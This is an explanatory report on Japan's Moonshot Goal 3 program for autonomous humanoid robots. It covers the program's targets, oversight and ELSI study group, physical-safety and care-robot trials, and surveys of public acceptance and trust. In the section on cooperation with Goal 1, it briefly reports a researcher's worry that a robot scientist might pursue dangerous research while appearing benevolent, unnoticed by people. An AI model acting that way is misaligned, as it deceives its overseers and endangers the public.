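# Safety, trust and ethics in Japan's Moonshot Goal 3 AI robot program

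## What is Goal 3, and what does it require of its robots?

Moonshot Goal 3 is a Japanese government research program that aims to create, by 2050, robots that learn and act by themselves and live alongside people. It is one of ten goals in the Moonshot Research and Development Program, in which the government sets distant aims, such as fault-tolerant quantum computing or the control of typhoons, and funds research on them for up to ten years. Research on Goal 3 began in late 2020. The roboticist Toshio Fukuda directed the program for its first five years, with projects on nursing care, automated laboratory science and work on the Moon. Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo took over in December 2025. The program now concentrates on the general-purpose autonomous humanoid, a human-shaped robot that should do, without step-by-step instruction, essentially any task a person can. Officials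 use "AI robot" to mean a robot and the AI that controls it, treated as one thing.

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), a Cabinet Office body, sets the goal and decides in the fifth year whether the research continues, according to the Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度ＣＳＴＩ５年目評価における付帯事項への対応について（目標１・２・３・６）* (2026). The education ministry, MEXT, writes a "research concept" that turns the goal into research tasks. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) funds and manages the work. The program director oversees all the projects, and a project manager leads each one. All of these bodies use the abbreviation ELSI for the ethical, legal and social issues a technology raises. For robots that lift patients or share pavements, these issues range from human dignity to medical and road traffic law.

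### The targets for 2030, old and new

CSTI adopted the goal in January 2020 with three targets for 2050, which it has not changed since. The first is a robot that has physical abilities at least equal to a person's, that people accept without unease, and that grows with them through life. The second is a robot system that discovers scientific principles on its own. The third is a robot that judges, acts and grows by itself in places where people can hardly work. Each target also had an intermediate target for 2030, but in November 2025 CSTI replaced those three with two new ones.

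The Japanese and English texts differ in ways that matter here. The table sets close translations from MEXT's *ムーンショット目標３ 研究開発構想* (2020) and CSTI's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度５年目評価について（案）（目標３）* (2025) beside two English versions. The English for the old targets comes from the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3* page, which still lists them, and the English for the new targets comes from the call for proposals, Kuniyoshi's *Moonshot Goal3 PD's policy*.

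| Target for 2030 | Japanese text, in close translation | English text |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: robots among people | Acts together with people under certain rules; 90% or more of people feel no *iwakan* | "behave well with humans under certain conditions"; "over 90% of people" feel comfortable |
| 2020: science | Aims to discover principles and solutions automatically for specific problems | Aims to "support the process of discovery" for specific problems |
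| 2020: difficult environments | Operates autonomously under human supervision in specific situations | "operate unattended under human supervision in specific circumstances" |
| 2025: prototype | A humanoid that, with human assistance, completes a series of tasks at a specific site, copes with change without *iwakan* for practical purposes, and could attract private investment | Completes tasks "with human assistance, adapting to changing conditions seamlessly and practically"; "suitable for private investment" |
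| 2025: foundations | The basis of the elements needed for a humanoid that can handle any situation | Foundations for humanoids "capable of adapting to any situation" |

*Iwakan* is a sense that something is off. A person can feel no *iwakan* around a robot and still not be comfortable, so the English version of the 2020 target is more demanding than the Japanese one. Neither version specifies who the 90% are, how long they should spend with the robot or what questions they should answer. The new target drops the percentage. *Iwakan* still appears in the Japanese version, but the word now describes how smoothly the robot copes with changing circumstances rather than how people react to it. The English version has only "seamlessly", so an English reader would not know that the two targets share a term.

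The supervision target is confusing in English because it describes a robot as operating "unattended" and yet under supervision. The Japanese adverb means "autonomously", and MEXT translated it that way elsewhere in its *R&D concept of "Realization of AI robots that autonomously learn"* (2020). Supervision was also one stage of a longer plan. In the Moonshot International Symposium's *Expanding frontiers through co-evolution of AI and robots* (2019), the working group that drafted the goal planned for robots that work unattended under supervision by 2030, unattended in certain circumstances by 2040, and around the clock in any weather by 2050. It expected that people would still monitor robots on civil engineering sites in 2040.

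The prototype target has "assistance" (*shien*), meaning help in getting the work done, where the old one had "supervision" (*kantoku*), meaning watching over it. This change does not show that CSTI has given up on supervision, because the old phrase belonged only to the target for difficult environments and disappeared with that target. CSTI's evaluation contains no argument for less oversight, and a person helping a robot through a task is usually close enough to see what it does. The new target does not state who watches the robot or what powers that person has, though the old one did not specify those powers either.

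### Why CSTI changed course

At a hearing on 24 April 2025, minuted in CSTI's *総合科学技術・イノベーション会議有識者議員懇談会［公開議題］議事概要* (2025), a JST official told council members that the projects were on course for their five-year milestones. But the official said the program needed a fundamental rethink because generative AI had advanced quickly and humanoids had attracted enormous investment. A Cabinet Office official added that the program's expert review council saw Nvidia, Tesla and China as attacking Japan from three sides. Fukuda replied that foreign humanoids could walk but lacked good sensors and could not care for anyone, and that Japan should build on its own methods for learning from little data.

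JST planned to make robots that live with people the core of the program. It considered merging the science robots into the humanoid work and spinning out the technology for difficult environments.

In its evaluation of 28 November 2025, CSTI took much the same view. It recorded steady progress, including care robot prototypes and a trial installation of solar panels on a simulated lunar surface. It also noted that companies, mainly in the United States and China, were connecting generative AI to humanoids and testing them in factories and warehouses. CSTI reasoned that a robot able to fit in completely should have a human shape, because people design objects, tools and buildings for human bodies. It wanted technology by 2030 that would attract large private investment, and younger research leaders who could carry on after the program ends. It also asked the program to keep exploring uses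 in science, at disaster sites and on the Moon. CSTI did not include safety among its reasons for the change. It mentioned ELSI once, in the follow-up conditions, as one subject of a cooperation plan with Moonshot Goal 1, the sister program on remotely operated avatars.

*目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」* (Kuniyoshi, 2026) reports the findings of an outside evaluation of the program's first five years. The evaluators gave the top grade to five of the eight projects they rated, but judged it uncertain whether the program as a whole would meet some milestones. They saw a gap between Fukuda's concept and what the teams were doing, and results that stayed within individual projects.

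### The fourteen projects

JST opened a new call in October 2025, a month before CSTI's decision, on the basis of the draft targets. From 53 applicants the program chose 14 project managers, more than half of them under fifty. Kuniyoshi sorts their projects into three categories, with ceilings on direct costs:

- **Integrated research**, 3 projects, up to 3 billion yen each over five years. These teams develop both a robot body and the intelligence to complete whole tasks.
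- **Specialised research**, 4 projects, up to 1 billion yen each over five years, on part of the problem.
- **Elemental research**, 7 projects, up to 100 million yen each over three years, on new and unproven principles, with a possible two-year extension.

If every project received its maximum funding, the total would be 13.7 billion yen, with about two-thirds going to the integrated projects. Tetsuya Ogata's team at Waseda University wants its care robot AIREC to change a patient's nappy by 2030, which includes turning, wiping and dressing the person. Kento Kawaharazuka at the University of Tokyo is working towards robots that can handle house moves and unfamiliar household chores. Kensuke Harada at Osaka University has chosen construction and manufacturing sites, where a humanoid would attach loads for lifting and carry out daily inspections autonomously.

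One elemental project, led by Kenjiro Tadakuma, is mainly about safety. It works on robot hands and arms whose mechanics limit dangerous force even when the controller fails. Another, led by Chihiro Nakagawa, will try to build law, ethics and social norms into the design of a robot for public spaces.

The expert review council approved this plan on 14 July 2026, although CSTI had asked for approval within the fiscal year that ended in March. Kuniyoshi used the occasion to ask for more money. He would add themes including system-wide safety and trustworthiness, and the ability to decide autonomously when communications fail. Nine days later, the Cabinet Office reported that additional funds would go towards new themes, more prototypes and more AI researchers, but it did not name the themes.

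### What the documents require on safety and ELSI

The earliest and most concrete safety proposals came from the symposium's working group in 2019. Under "Security", it wrote that developers must consider at what level a robot stops safely when parts break or malfunction. It called for "double and triple safety measures" at every level, from the whole service down to components and materials. Under "ELSI", it warned that a contaminated learning environment, hacking or a virus might make a robot "antisocial", and it asked for tamper resistance, meaning software and hardware whose inner workings and stored data are hard to analyse. It also said that robots should respect human dignity and rights within existing law, and that stakeholders should talk to one another. Its technology list included AI that comes with quality assurance and can explain its results for around 2030, and "AI with ethics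 like human" for 2050.

This was a proposal, and little of it reached the documents that applicants had to follow. In its 2020 research concept, MEXT promised only to consider a system for researchers from various fields to take part in ELSI. In the supplement, Fukuda asked applicants to take ELSI into account when explaining how their robots would enter society, and "encouraged" ELSI researchers to join. Neither text mentions safe stopping, layered safeguards or tamper resistance. The ELSI study group, a panel of outside scholars, later examined the first projects, and its paper came out as Fukuda's *目標３ ELSI 論点整理* (2025).

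The revised concept made safety and ethics part of the research tasks. A draft of September 2025, MEXT's *ムーンショット目標３ 研究開発構想案* (2025), describes a robot body with a "safe and efficient structure" and an intelligence that can generate behaviour that takes the situation and ethical aspects into account. It also repeats, almost word for word, the 2020 promise to consider a structure for ELSI researchers. JST (2025) announced on 16 December that the concept had been revised. Kuniyoshi's slides of July 2026 list the safe body and the ethics-aware intelligence as main research tasks of the present program, in the same words as the draft. They omit the promise about ELSI researchers, so only the draft is certain to include it.

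The 2025 call sets only one firm ELSI requirement, which is that integrated projects must cover "ethical, legal, and social issues" along with industry partnerships and use in society. Kuniyoshi set no such requirement for specialised or elemental projects, so 11 of the 14 projects don't have to address these issues, though some, like Nakagawa's, do. The call is even less strict about safety. Kuniyoshi expects "assurance of safety and reliability" to follow from research on robot bodies that need little computation to move stably.

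The 2019 safeguards would be the easiest requirements to test. An engineer can disable a sensor or a joint and see whether the robot stops without hurting anyone, or hire someone to attack the software. The 90% target was testable too, once somebody had chosen the sample and the question. For the present program, Kuniyoshi has set demonstrations. By 2028, a robot must complete at least one task that earlier robots could not do, despite some disturbance. By 2030, a prototype must complete tasks from at least two kinds of site while items go missing or the layout changes. Observers can check both, but there is no limit on human assistance, so a robot that needs constant help might pass.

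The program documents give no comparable test for the safe body or the ethics-aware behaviour. They set no force limit, injury threshold or safety standard for the body, and no set of cases for judging the behaviour. Kuniyoshi also wants the basic technology for a theory of safe cooperation between people and robots by 2030, again without a threshold. CSTI had told the program to adopt benchmarks for comparison with foreign rivals, and he chose one for versatility and adaptability and another for intelligence based on force and touch. Neither measures safety, even though a strategy analysis in the same slides recommends that Goal 3 compete with the United States and China on safety and reliability. Under the ELSI condition, a reviewer can check that an integrated project has a plan and people to carry it out, but the call doesn't specify what the plan must achieve.

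## Who handles the ethical, legal and social issues, and what say does the public have?

In its first five years, Goal 3 dealt with ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) mainly through the ELSI study group, whose report came out in November 2025. Some projects also had their own ELSI researchers, and JST runs an ELSI subcommittee for the Moonshot goals it manages.

### The study group

The study group was part of Goal 3, not an independent review body. Its leader, the sociologist Toshio Tomoeda, was one of Fukuda's advisers. Fukuda put his name to the report, and two JST officials acted as the secretariat.

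The other members came from outside Goal 3. The ELSI report lists six of them: Setsuko Aoki, who specialises in space law; Minao Kukita, a philosopher of technology; Takanori Hirano, a sociologist; and the legal scholars Tatsuhiko Inatani, Mayu Terada and Takehiro Ohya. Ohya's field is legal philosophy, according to a health ministry list of experts. Inatani left in March 2025, and Terada and Ohya joined in April. All six were university academics, and the group included no patients, care workers or other likely users of the robots.

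Between April 2024 and September 2025, the group held discussions with the managers of all eight projects then running and 20 of their colleagues. Its members wrote up the results as an internal report in fiscal 2024 and then updated it for the public.

These discussions started more than three years after the first projects did, which is late by JST's own standards. JST's *自然科学系研究者のためのELSI解説* (2021), a primer for natural scientists in the Moonshot program, compares ELSI work to a car's steering wheel rather than its brake. It advises researchers to start early, because problems that surface when a technology is ready for use are more expensive and do more damage to trust. When the study group's report became public, new projects were about to replace the ones it had examined.

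### What the report covers

The report is mainly for researchers who already know something about AI and robots, though Fukuda hoped others would read it too. It covers the issues that the eight projects might raise in 2030 and 2050, as well as those raised by robots that later projects might develop. Its five chapters deal with the decision to treat AI and robots together, autonomy and responsibility for accidents, data, the Moon, and social acceptance.

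The members treated AI and robots together because AI increasingly controls how robots move. They left out questions about robots alone, on the grounds that industry bodies already have standards and the law already regulates parts such as actuators, which drive a robot's joints. They planned to follow the wider debate on AI, including the EU's AI Act, as needed, and did not think they would miss anything this way. But they also pointed out that the existing limits on force and speed date from a time when people gave the commands, and the report does not examine whether those standards still work when AI gives the commands.

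A care robot may collect and store personal information to give better care. The members compared two views of who should control it. If data is private property, it belongs to the person it describes, or perhaps to the company that paid to collect and process it, but the owner can withhold data that would do more good if others had it. If data is a public good, institutions should share it widely, because records become more useful when combined. Researchers looking for a treatment for a rare disease, for example, need data from many places. But free sharing can expose people to discrimination, and companies may stop investing in data that anyone can use.

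The members concluded that neither view gives a complete answer and recommended weighing drawbacks and benefits case by case. Japanese legal thinking links privacy to the right to pursue happiness in Article 13 of the constitution, and the law relies heavily on people consenting to the use of their data. The members questioned how well consent protects people in a complicated digital society. They added that Article 13 could also support more data sharing, if it leads to care that suits each person better.

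This is a reasonable account of the dilemma, but the chapter does not apply it to any particular robot. A team building a care robot would still have to decide what the robot may record in someone's bedroom, how long to keep the recordings and who may see them.

The Moon chapter is more than twice as long and much more concrete. It covers Yasuharu Kunii's project on swarms of small exploring robots and Kazuya Yoshida's project on robots made of modules that can be rearranged. States must register the objects they launch into space, but they have no settled practice for objects that separate or combine. When Japan's lunar orbiter Kaguya released two small satellites, Japan registered both but counted a single launch. Russia has sometimes registered satellites released by its military satellites as new launches. Yoshida's robots would be a harder case because modules from different missions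 could form a new robot.

Liability on the Moon is also unclear. If a space object causes damage on the ground, the state that launched it owes unlimited compensation even if it did nothing wrong. In space, including on the Moon, the state pays only if it was at fault. The members questioned whether fault would remain a workable test once many complex systems, such as robots in a swarm, act together. They also found a gap in the definition of a "space object" as something people have sent up from Earth, since a robot built on the Moon partly out of lunar material might fall outside the rules.

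Shared facilities could make such failures more dangerous. When an uncrewed machine breaks down in space, usually only its owner suffers. But on a shared base, an out-of-control robot might wreck the communications or other equipment that people's life support depends on. The members thought the law might then treat the failure as a danger to the public, which it handles differently from ordinary damage.

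None of the fourteen current projects involves the Moon, so this chapter now applies mostly to research that has ended. Only the chapter on data, which is shorter and more general, applies to the program's current care robots.

### Issues, but no guidelines

Fukuda states in the introduction that the report is meant to set out the issues, not to give detailed guidelines. It does make a few recommendations, including that Japan should extend its patent law to objects in space, as France, Germany and the United States have done, and that the two lunar teams should patent their technology internationally. But project managers are free to ignore the report, which doesn't require any team to change a design, report back or get approval before a trial.

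Goal 9 of the Moonshot program, which aims to increase people's peace of mind and vitality, has gone further. JST's *Moonshot Goal 9 ELSI Guidelines* (2025) give policies for doing research and for bringing the results into use. JST released a provisional version in fiscal 2024, revised it after feedback from inside and outside the program, and added a checklist for researchers applying it. It also invites comments by email. Unlike Goal 3's report, the checklist sets out what researchers should do and gives reviewers something to go through with them afterwards, although a team could fill it in without much thought.

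The external evaluators of Goal 3's first five years, whose comments appear in Kuniyoshi's slides, praised the program for writing up and publishing the group's discussions, and hoped the report would help similar robot research in future. They did not assess whether any project had changed its work as a result, so the praise is fairly modest. Tomoeda and Fukuda were both listed as evaluators, though apparently to grade individual projects rather than the whole program.

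### ELSI researchers in the projects

Nine of the 28 participants, the largest group, came from Shigeki Sugano's project on a robot for care and housework. They included a team from Waseda University that worked on ELSI. Toshie Takahashi, a professor in the faculty of letters, led one of the project's research tasks as a principal investigator. Yoichiro Itakura, Shigeo Kawashima, Daisuke Kawai and Daisuke Harashima held posts at Waseda's robotics institute. The ELSI report gives their positions but not what each did. Researchers at Waseda also surveyed people's attitudes to robots.

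Ogata's integrated project, which succeeds Sugano's, has to address ELSI. The summaries of the three integrated projects in Kuniyoshi's slides and on the program's Goal 3 page don't mention ELSI or the Waseda group, but they are short and may well leave out some of the teams' plans. The clearest commitment is in Nakagawa's project on robots for public spaces. By 2028 the team wants to use virtual reality to identify robot movements that people don't find frightening or obstructive, and to use the findings in the robot's design.

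Neither the slides nor the Goal 3 page names a successor to the study group, which met with every project. The page lists seven advisers, who help the program director manage the program and evaluate its projects. Tomoeda is no longer among them. Six come from robotics, AI and industry, and the seventh, Kaori Karasawa, is a social psychologist. Karasawa has some background in ELSI, having contributed to the lead feature on new forms of transport in JST-RISTEX's *リンカ #02* (2022), the magazine of a JST program that funds ELSI research.

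### Working with other goals

Goal 3's teams can also turn to JST's ELSI subcommittee, which supports research across the goals. Tadashi Kobayashi of Osaka University chairs it, and the other members are four university scholars, a lawyer and a manager from the electronics company NEC. One of the scholars, Yuko Fujigaki, had been involved since before the program began. JST's *Summary of the WG session* (2019) lists her among the speakers on ELSI at the December 2019 symposium, where she described the EU's move towards "responsible research and innovation", the idea that research should reflect what society values. The subcommittee has only a supporting role, and program directors choose the project managers and decide which projects go ahead.

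Goal 3's most natural partner is Goal 1, the avatar program. The two goals held an online event on 8 November 2021, where three project managers presented their work and three researchers discussed its ethical and social side. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Issues concerning symbiosis, co-creation, and co-evolution of humans and avatars/robots* (2021) records about 80 participants from Japanese universities and companies and about 20 from abroad.

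Kanako Harada, who managed a Goal 3 project on robot scientists, said that people might fear robots that surpass them, and that researchers needed to understand this fear to overcome resistance. She also wondered whether people really want discoveries made without scientists, although this was her project's long-term aim. Yoshihiro Maruyama, who supervised ELSI and part of the AI research in her project, worried that a robot scientist might pursue dangerous research while appearing benevolent, without people noticing. Arisa Ema, who worked on ELSI for Goal 1, argued that researchers should think about who to create a desirable society with, as well as how. Kukita also spoke for Goal 1 at the event and later joined Goal 3's study group. The speakers agreed that such discussions were important, but the event produced no joint plan.

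CSTI demanded one four years later, covering basic technology and international standards as well as ELSI. In his July 2026 reply, Kuniyoshi suggested that people could operate Goal 3's humanoids remotely through Goal 1's avatar system. On standards, he promised to keep exchanging views with Goal 1's director and discuss specific forms of cooperation, but he offered nothing specific on ELSI.

Goal 1 would have plenty to contribute, since one of its projects is entirely about making avatars safe and trustworthy. That project supported a symposium in Kyoto, advertised by Japan's society for science and technology studies (科学技術社会論学会, 2025), where philosophers and legal scholars discussed technology that extends human abilities. Goal 1 has also planned a forum to collect proposals and opinions from citizens, according to a leaflet from NARO, the national agriculture and food research organisation.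 It would be sensible to start with remote operation, since both programs would need to know who is responsible for a humanoid that a distant operator only partly controls.

### Showing the work and listening to the public

The Moonshot program as a whole promises researchers opportunities to communicate with "diverse people" in order "to smoothly promote practical use of R&D results", according to an outline from AMED, the government's medical research agency. JST's primer sets a higher standard, describing communication about risk as a dialogue in which researchers discover problems they had missed. It warns them against announcing a conclusion and asking people to support it.

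The primer illustrates this with an experiment at Osaka Station. In 2014 a national research institute planned to analyse the movements of passers-by with about 90 cameras. It had dealt with the legal problems, but after citizens' groups protested, it filmed only extras who had given written consent, at night, in areas closed to the public. The primer suggests that holding workshops with citizens first might have left the researchers more freedom.

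Goal 3's own events have mostly shown people the research. JST's *ムーンショット目標１&目標３ キックオフシンポジウム* (2021) invited companies, universities and the public to learn about the projects at a free online event. The Harada project's news page lists a stand at an AI trade fair in May 2022 and a public event the following month with talks by Goal 3's project managers on what AI and robots can do for medicine. In March 2025 the program held a public symposium at Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo, where Harada's team exhibited equipment and posters.

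The largest showcase was Expo 2025 in Osaka. Four projects had displays in the Cabinet Office's "Moonshot Park" exhibition, and the teams of Yasuhisa Hirata and Shingo Shimoda gave demonstrations on stage to large audiences. The external evaluators praised this under the heading of dialogue with the public, but mentioned only displays and demonstrations there. In their comments on JST's support for the goals, they asked for more appearances at conferences and exhibitions to raise the research's profile. They did not ask for a way to collect visitors' views or to report how researchers had used those views.

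Visitors can ask questions at a stand, and the audience did so at the 2021 event, but the accounts of these events mention no project that changed its aims or design in response. People probably have more influence when they try out the robots. Hirata's team tested its care robots in "living labs", facilities for testing technology in realistic conditions, and the reactions of Nakagawa's volunteers should affect how the robot moves. Taking part in a trial can make a robot gentler or less intrusive, but it doesn't give participants a say in whether a care home should use one, or in which jobs the program should try to give robots.

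## How does Goal 3 study physical safety, trust and acceptance?

Goal 3's projects have mainly studied whether robots that work among people can injure them and whether people feel at ease with them. They have done much less work on whether people trust a robot only as far as it is reliable. These three questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can differ. For example, patients may fear a robot that lifts them safely, or feel at ease with an unsafe one because it has a pleasant voice.

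### Bodies and movements that fail safely

Robots usually avoid hurting people by detecting them with sensors and using software to slow or stop the motors. This protection is lost if the software fails. Kenjiro Tadakuma's current project therefore builds protection into the hand and arm. According to the program's Goal 3 page, his team uses underactuation, in which a few motors drive a larger number of joints, and mechanical links that make the joints move together. If part of a finger meets an obstacle, the other joints can keep closing around the obstacle without a new command, which spreads the force.

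Kuniyoshi's slides show a robot body that gives way to sideways force but still supports a load against gravity. This would suit care work, where a robot needs a lot of force to hold a person up but should never push hard against them. The team plans to build this principle into a hand by 2028, using magnetic springs and parts that switch between soft and stiff. The mechanics can limit how hard a robot squeezes but can't stop it from letting go at the wrong moment or handing someone the wrong medicine.

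Yoshinobu Kawahara, also at Osaka University, works on how robots respond to unexpected contact. He starts from dynamic movement primitives, a standard way to describe movement with equations. One part pulls the arm towards its goal like a damped spring, and another shapes the path. If someone knocks the arm aside, the spring part brings it back.

Kawahara wants to use Koopman analysis to learn such movements from data. This method describes a complicated system through a longer list of quantities, z, which a fixed matrix K updates at each step: z(t+1) = K z(t). Disturbances die away if all the eigenvalues of K have magnitudes below 1, so researchers can check stability by computing them, provided that K describes the real robot well. The team plans to measure the method's performance in simulation and on a robot arm by 2028.

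A stable robot can still be unsafe. If its arm has hit a person who can't move away, returning to its path means pushing into them again, so the robot also has to detect what it has touched. Fumiya Iida's project could help, since it aims to cover a humanoid's whole body with touch sensors by 2028. However, it plans to demonstrate tasks that use whole-body contact, not safety.

Kuniyoshi wants a basis for a theory of safe cooperation by 2030. The theory would presumably have to connect the force a robot can produce, how it moves in response to contact and the information it has about the person. His slides do not assign this theory to any project.

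### What the first projects tried with people

In the program's first five years, Shigeki Sugano's project did much of the research on physical contact. Its main test robot, Dry-AIREC, learned to help people roll over, sit up and put on socks. Sugano's final report describes a method for turning a patient from back to side, developed by Etsuko Kobayashi's group at the University of Tokyo. A depth camera estimates the person's build, and a model uses this to plan the movement's path. The robot turns the knees first, which reduces the force it needs to push up the rest of the body.

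Kobayashi's group compared the planned path with the way older people were turned in a care facility, but tested the robot only on mannequins and healthy volunteers. It makes sense not to start with the frailest patients, but these tests don't show how the robot would handle fragile skin or stiff joints.

Yasuhisa Hirata's project instead used many smaller, often soft robots that each help with part of a movement. His final report, *活力ある社会を創る適応自在 AI ロボット群*, describes a holder that wraps around the body and steadies the trunk. Tadakuma, who worked on this project before starting his current one, designed an arm that lengthens by turning itself outward from the tip, so it hardly slides against the skin while supporting a person's weight.

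The table gives the main published figures from the two final reports.

| Test | Who or what took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sugano: talking to a person while helping them sit up | Six recorded attempts to train and check the system | Identified the stage of the movement with 90% accuracy; at most 12% of replies broke the conversation |
| Sugano: turning a person in bed | Mannequins and healthy volunteers, number not given | Robot carried out the movement; no contact forces given |
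| Sugano: folding clothes at Expo 2025 | No physical contact with people | About 6,000 operations over 12 days, 90% successful |
| Hirata: support for standing up and walking | Number not given | Took up to 34 kilograms of load off the user |
| Hirata: moving a person across a bed | A human body, number not given | 10 millimetres per second |
| Hirata: recording daily activity with sensors | More than 45 older people and people with spinal cord injuries | 178 days of recordings in Japan and Switzerland; not a robot trial |

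These figures show that the machines worked, but give little evidence of how safe they are. At 10 millimetres per second, for example, moving someone half a metre across a bed takes 50 seconds. That leaves time to stop, but Hirata doesn't report the pressure on the body or how the person felt. Sugano reports that a joint-stretching exercise caused neither harm nor anxiety, but not how many people took part or how the team measured anxiety.

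Hirata's colleagues at the National Center for Geriatrics and Gerontology also tested robots, including one designed to soften the impact of a fall. They concluded that the robots were safe and made people more willing to attempt things. Both findings matter because many older people avoid walking for fear of falling. But a person who feels protected may also take more risks, so a trial should count falls as well as ask about confidence. Hirata's report does not include a count of falls.

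The external evaluators gave both projects the top grade. They praised Sugano's team for robots that learned movements from little data and succeeded often, and Hirata's team for original machines and trials in a living lab. Neither summary includes an injury rate or a safety threshold.

### Risks that the standards did not cover well

Kobayashi's group also examined existing safety standards, using the example of a robot that leads someone by the hand through a care home. The group found that power failure, falls, skin friction, the frailty of older people and mistakes by the robot or the user needed particular attention under ISO 13482, an international safety standard for service robots. It concluded that the standards in force during the project did not adequately cover robots that support people through physical contact, care for older people or operate medical devices.

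The group helped set up a Robotics Society of Japan committee that drafted guidance on general-purpose robots that carry medical equipment, with an ultrasound robot as the main example. In Hirata's project, Kohei Okabe of Japan's occupational safety institute tested commercial products and prototypes to prepare safety criteria for robots that help older people care for each other. The final report doesn't give the criteria. Hirata also helped establish an IEEE working group, P7017, which covers the ethics of AI robots but not limits on force or speed.

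The current focus on humanoids adds to these problems. Many wheeled robots stop safely when their power is cut, but a two-legged robot falls over, possibly onto the person it is helping. Kensuke Harada's construction humanoid is meant to walk, so his team will need to make sure it can stop safely as well as work safely.

Kenta Kuwana of Tokyo Denki University, who led the work on risk in Sugano's project, questioned how manufacturers usually manage risk. A manufacturer normally assumes that people will use a product as intended, assesses the remaining risks beforehand and asks users to accept them. But a care robot takes on new tasks, and the people it helps may become weaker or more confused. Kuwana's examples in the project's fiscal 2024 report include a child who touches the robot despite a warning, and a person who moves out of the camera's view while following the robot's exercises.

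He proposed that the robot assess risks and agree with the person on what to do as it works. Separate sensors in the room would monitor the person and the robot's condition. They would catch problems the robot can't detect itself, but safety would then depend on those systems working too. Agreement during a task is also hard to get from someone with dementia, or from someone halfway out of bed who can hardly refuse to continue. A care home would still need to set limits that the robot keeps to regardless of what the person agrees to.

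### Measuring whether people feel at ease

The largest study of attitudes came from Toshie Takahashi's ELSI team at Waseda University, within Sugano's project. In fiscal 2021 the team interviewed 30 people aged 12 to 24 in Japan and held similar interviews in the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the project's report for that year. It used the answers to draft a questionnaire in four parts:

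- how people think of AI robots;
- how they already use them;
- what opportunities and risks, hopes and fears they see;
- how well they could adapt to a society with such robots.

The surveys eventually reached about 10,000 people across the three countries. The project's reports do not give the full questions or any results, such as the share of people who would accept a robot in their home. In fiscal 2022 the team used the data to propose changes to AIREC's design, but it also re-examined how reliable the data were and what conclusions the sampling could support. The final report describes the survey as preliminary and the data as not yet shared or published.

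The focus on young people makes sense for a goal set for 2050, when the interviewees will be in their forties or early fifties and many may be choosing care for their parents. But their answers don't show what people who need care now, or the staff who would work beside the robots, think. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* (2025), from outside Goal 3, is better suited to that because it reports on older people, families, care workers and developers in Japan. Openness to using robots influenced the willingness of both users and developers, but other factors differed between the two groups, so developers shouldn't assume that users share their concerns.

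Takahashi's team made its survey part of a four-step plan for global acceptance, set out in JST's *Smart Robot that is Close to One Person for a Lifetime* (2025). The plan calls for researchers to study needs and attitudes in different cultures, write principles for developing robots, build these into a robot's design and control through experiments, and then produce a toolkit that teaches people to use robots well. The team drafted the principles and wrote checklists for care, convenience stores and housework, covering physical, psychological, privacy and environmental risks. It applied a checklist to the demonstrations at Expo 2025 and used interviews there to learn more about psychological risks. The final report doesn't mention a finished toolkit.

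Two current projects are looking for more direct evidence of discomfort. In Chihiro Nakagawa's virtual-reality tests, researchers can change how fast or how close a robot passes without risking a collision. This safety is also the method's main weakness, because people who know nothing can hit them may be less afraid than on a real pavement. The team will need to repeat at least some of the tests with a physical robot.

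Natsue Yoshimura at the Institute of Science Tokyo is looking for bodily signs of discomfort when a robot helps someone move. People can often sense how fast and how firmly to guide another person. To help robots do the same, her team will record several kinds of biological signals in humans and monkeys, then try to find simpler measurements that a robot could use. By 2028, the team wants a method for detecting how much force feels comfortable, which could be especially useful for patients who can't describe what they feel. The researchers will have to distinguish discomfort from effort or surprise, which may produce similar signals. Comfort also doesn't ensure safety, since a movement can feel comfortable while it strains a joint.

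None of this work tests the old 90% target for *iwakan*. The two final reports, the ELSI report and the published summaries of the external evaluation contain no measurement of it. The Waseda survey was large enough to produce a percentage, but its questions were about AI robots in general, whereas the target was about people acting together with an actual robot. The Expo display, where nearly 17,000 people visited Sugano's robots over 12 days, might have offered a better opportunity. A short questionnaire there would have given the program a first figure, although visitors to a robot display are not a representative sample of the public.

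The choice of a human shape also needs testing. Kuniyoshi's slides suggest that a human-like size and outline, with rounded forms, reassure people, and that a human-like face and gestures make a robot easier to understand. The ELSI report discusses the uncanny valley, the unease people may feel when something looks or feels almost human. The ELSI members thought the first projects would avoid this because their robots' hands and arms were plainly artificial. Later humanoids may not avoid it, particularly if they have soft skin and expressive faces.

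### Does trust match reliability?

The clothes-folding demonstration shows why comfort is a poor guide to how much people should trust a robot. The robot succeeded in 90% of 6,000 operations, so it failed about 600 times. That is a good result for laundry, where a person can pick up the shirt and start again, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable for moving patients out of bed. Researchers could test whether people's trust is well placed by asking them to predict when the robot will fail and comparing their predictions with what it does. They could also check whether people step in at the right time. Neither final report describes such a test.

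When Kuniyoshi asked for more funding in July 2026, he described the proposed theme of system-wide safety and trust as the ability to learn from people, communicate with them and behave accordingly. These abilities could help a robot warn someone that it is unsure or understand a request to stop, but they are not evidence that the whole robot stays safe when a sensor, the software or part of the body fails.

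The slides also describe the existing 14 projects as covering the basic research needed for the 2030 targets, and the extra themes as extending it. This treats system-level safety as an addition, even though a humanoid's safety depends on how its parts work together. For example, a hand that limits its own force does little to protect a patient if the robot falls on them. The extra themes were still proposals under discussion in July.

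### Accepting robots because there is no one else

The ELSI study group's chapter on acceptance covers more than people's feelings about a particular robot. For 2030, the group expected experiments and limited use. Care home managers may want robots to relieve staff shortages, while staff may know little about them and fear for their jobs or dislike working with robots. The group suggested building robots that teach people how to use them, and fully explaining the planned system during trials.

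The members worried most about an early accident. If a robot injured a small child or an older person during the first trials, the public might reject the technology and adoption could stop. The members therefore advised preparing carefully and gradually building a record of uses that everyone can support, alongside public discussion. This is good advice as long as developers don't treat an accident mainly as a threat to the program's reputation. Developers will also need to report injuries and near misses openly, or people will have no sound basis for trusting the robots.

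The members thought that by 2050 robots might cause fewer accidents than people and still be unacceptable. People tolerate human mistakes that they would not forgive in a machine. Refusing the safer option can look irrational because it means more injuries, but the members also gave a good reason for caution. A technology can reduce the total risk while concentrating the remaining risk on a minority.

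Suppose 10,000 care home residents each have a 1% annual chance of an accident, giving about 100 accidents a year. Robots reduce the total to 60, but 30 of these happen to a group of 500 people whose bodies the robots handle badly. The risk for that group rises from 1% to 6%, even though residents are safer on average. Tests on mannequins and healthy volunteers could easily miss such a group. Developers would need to publish accident rates for people with different bodies and disabilities, as well as the average.

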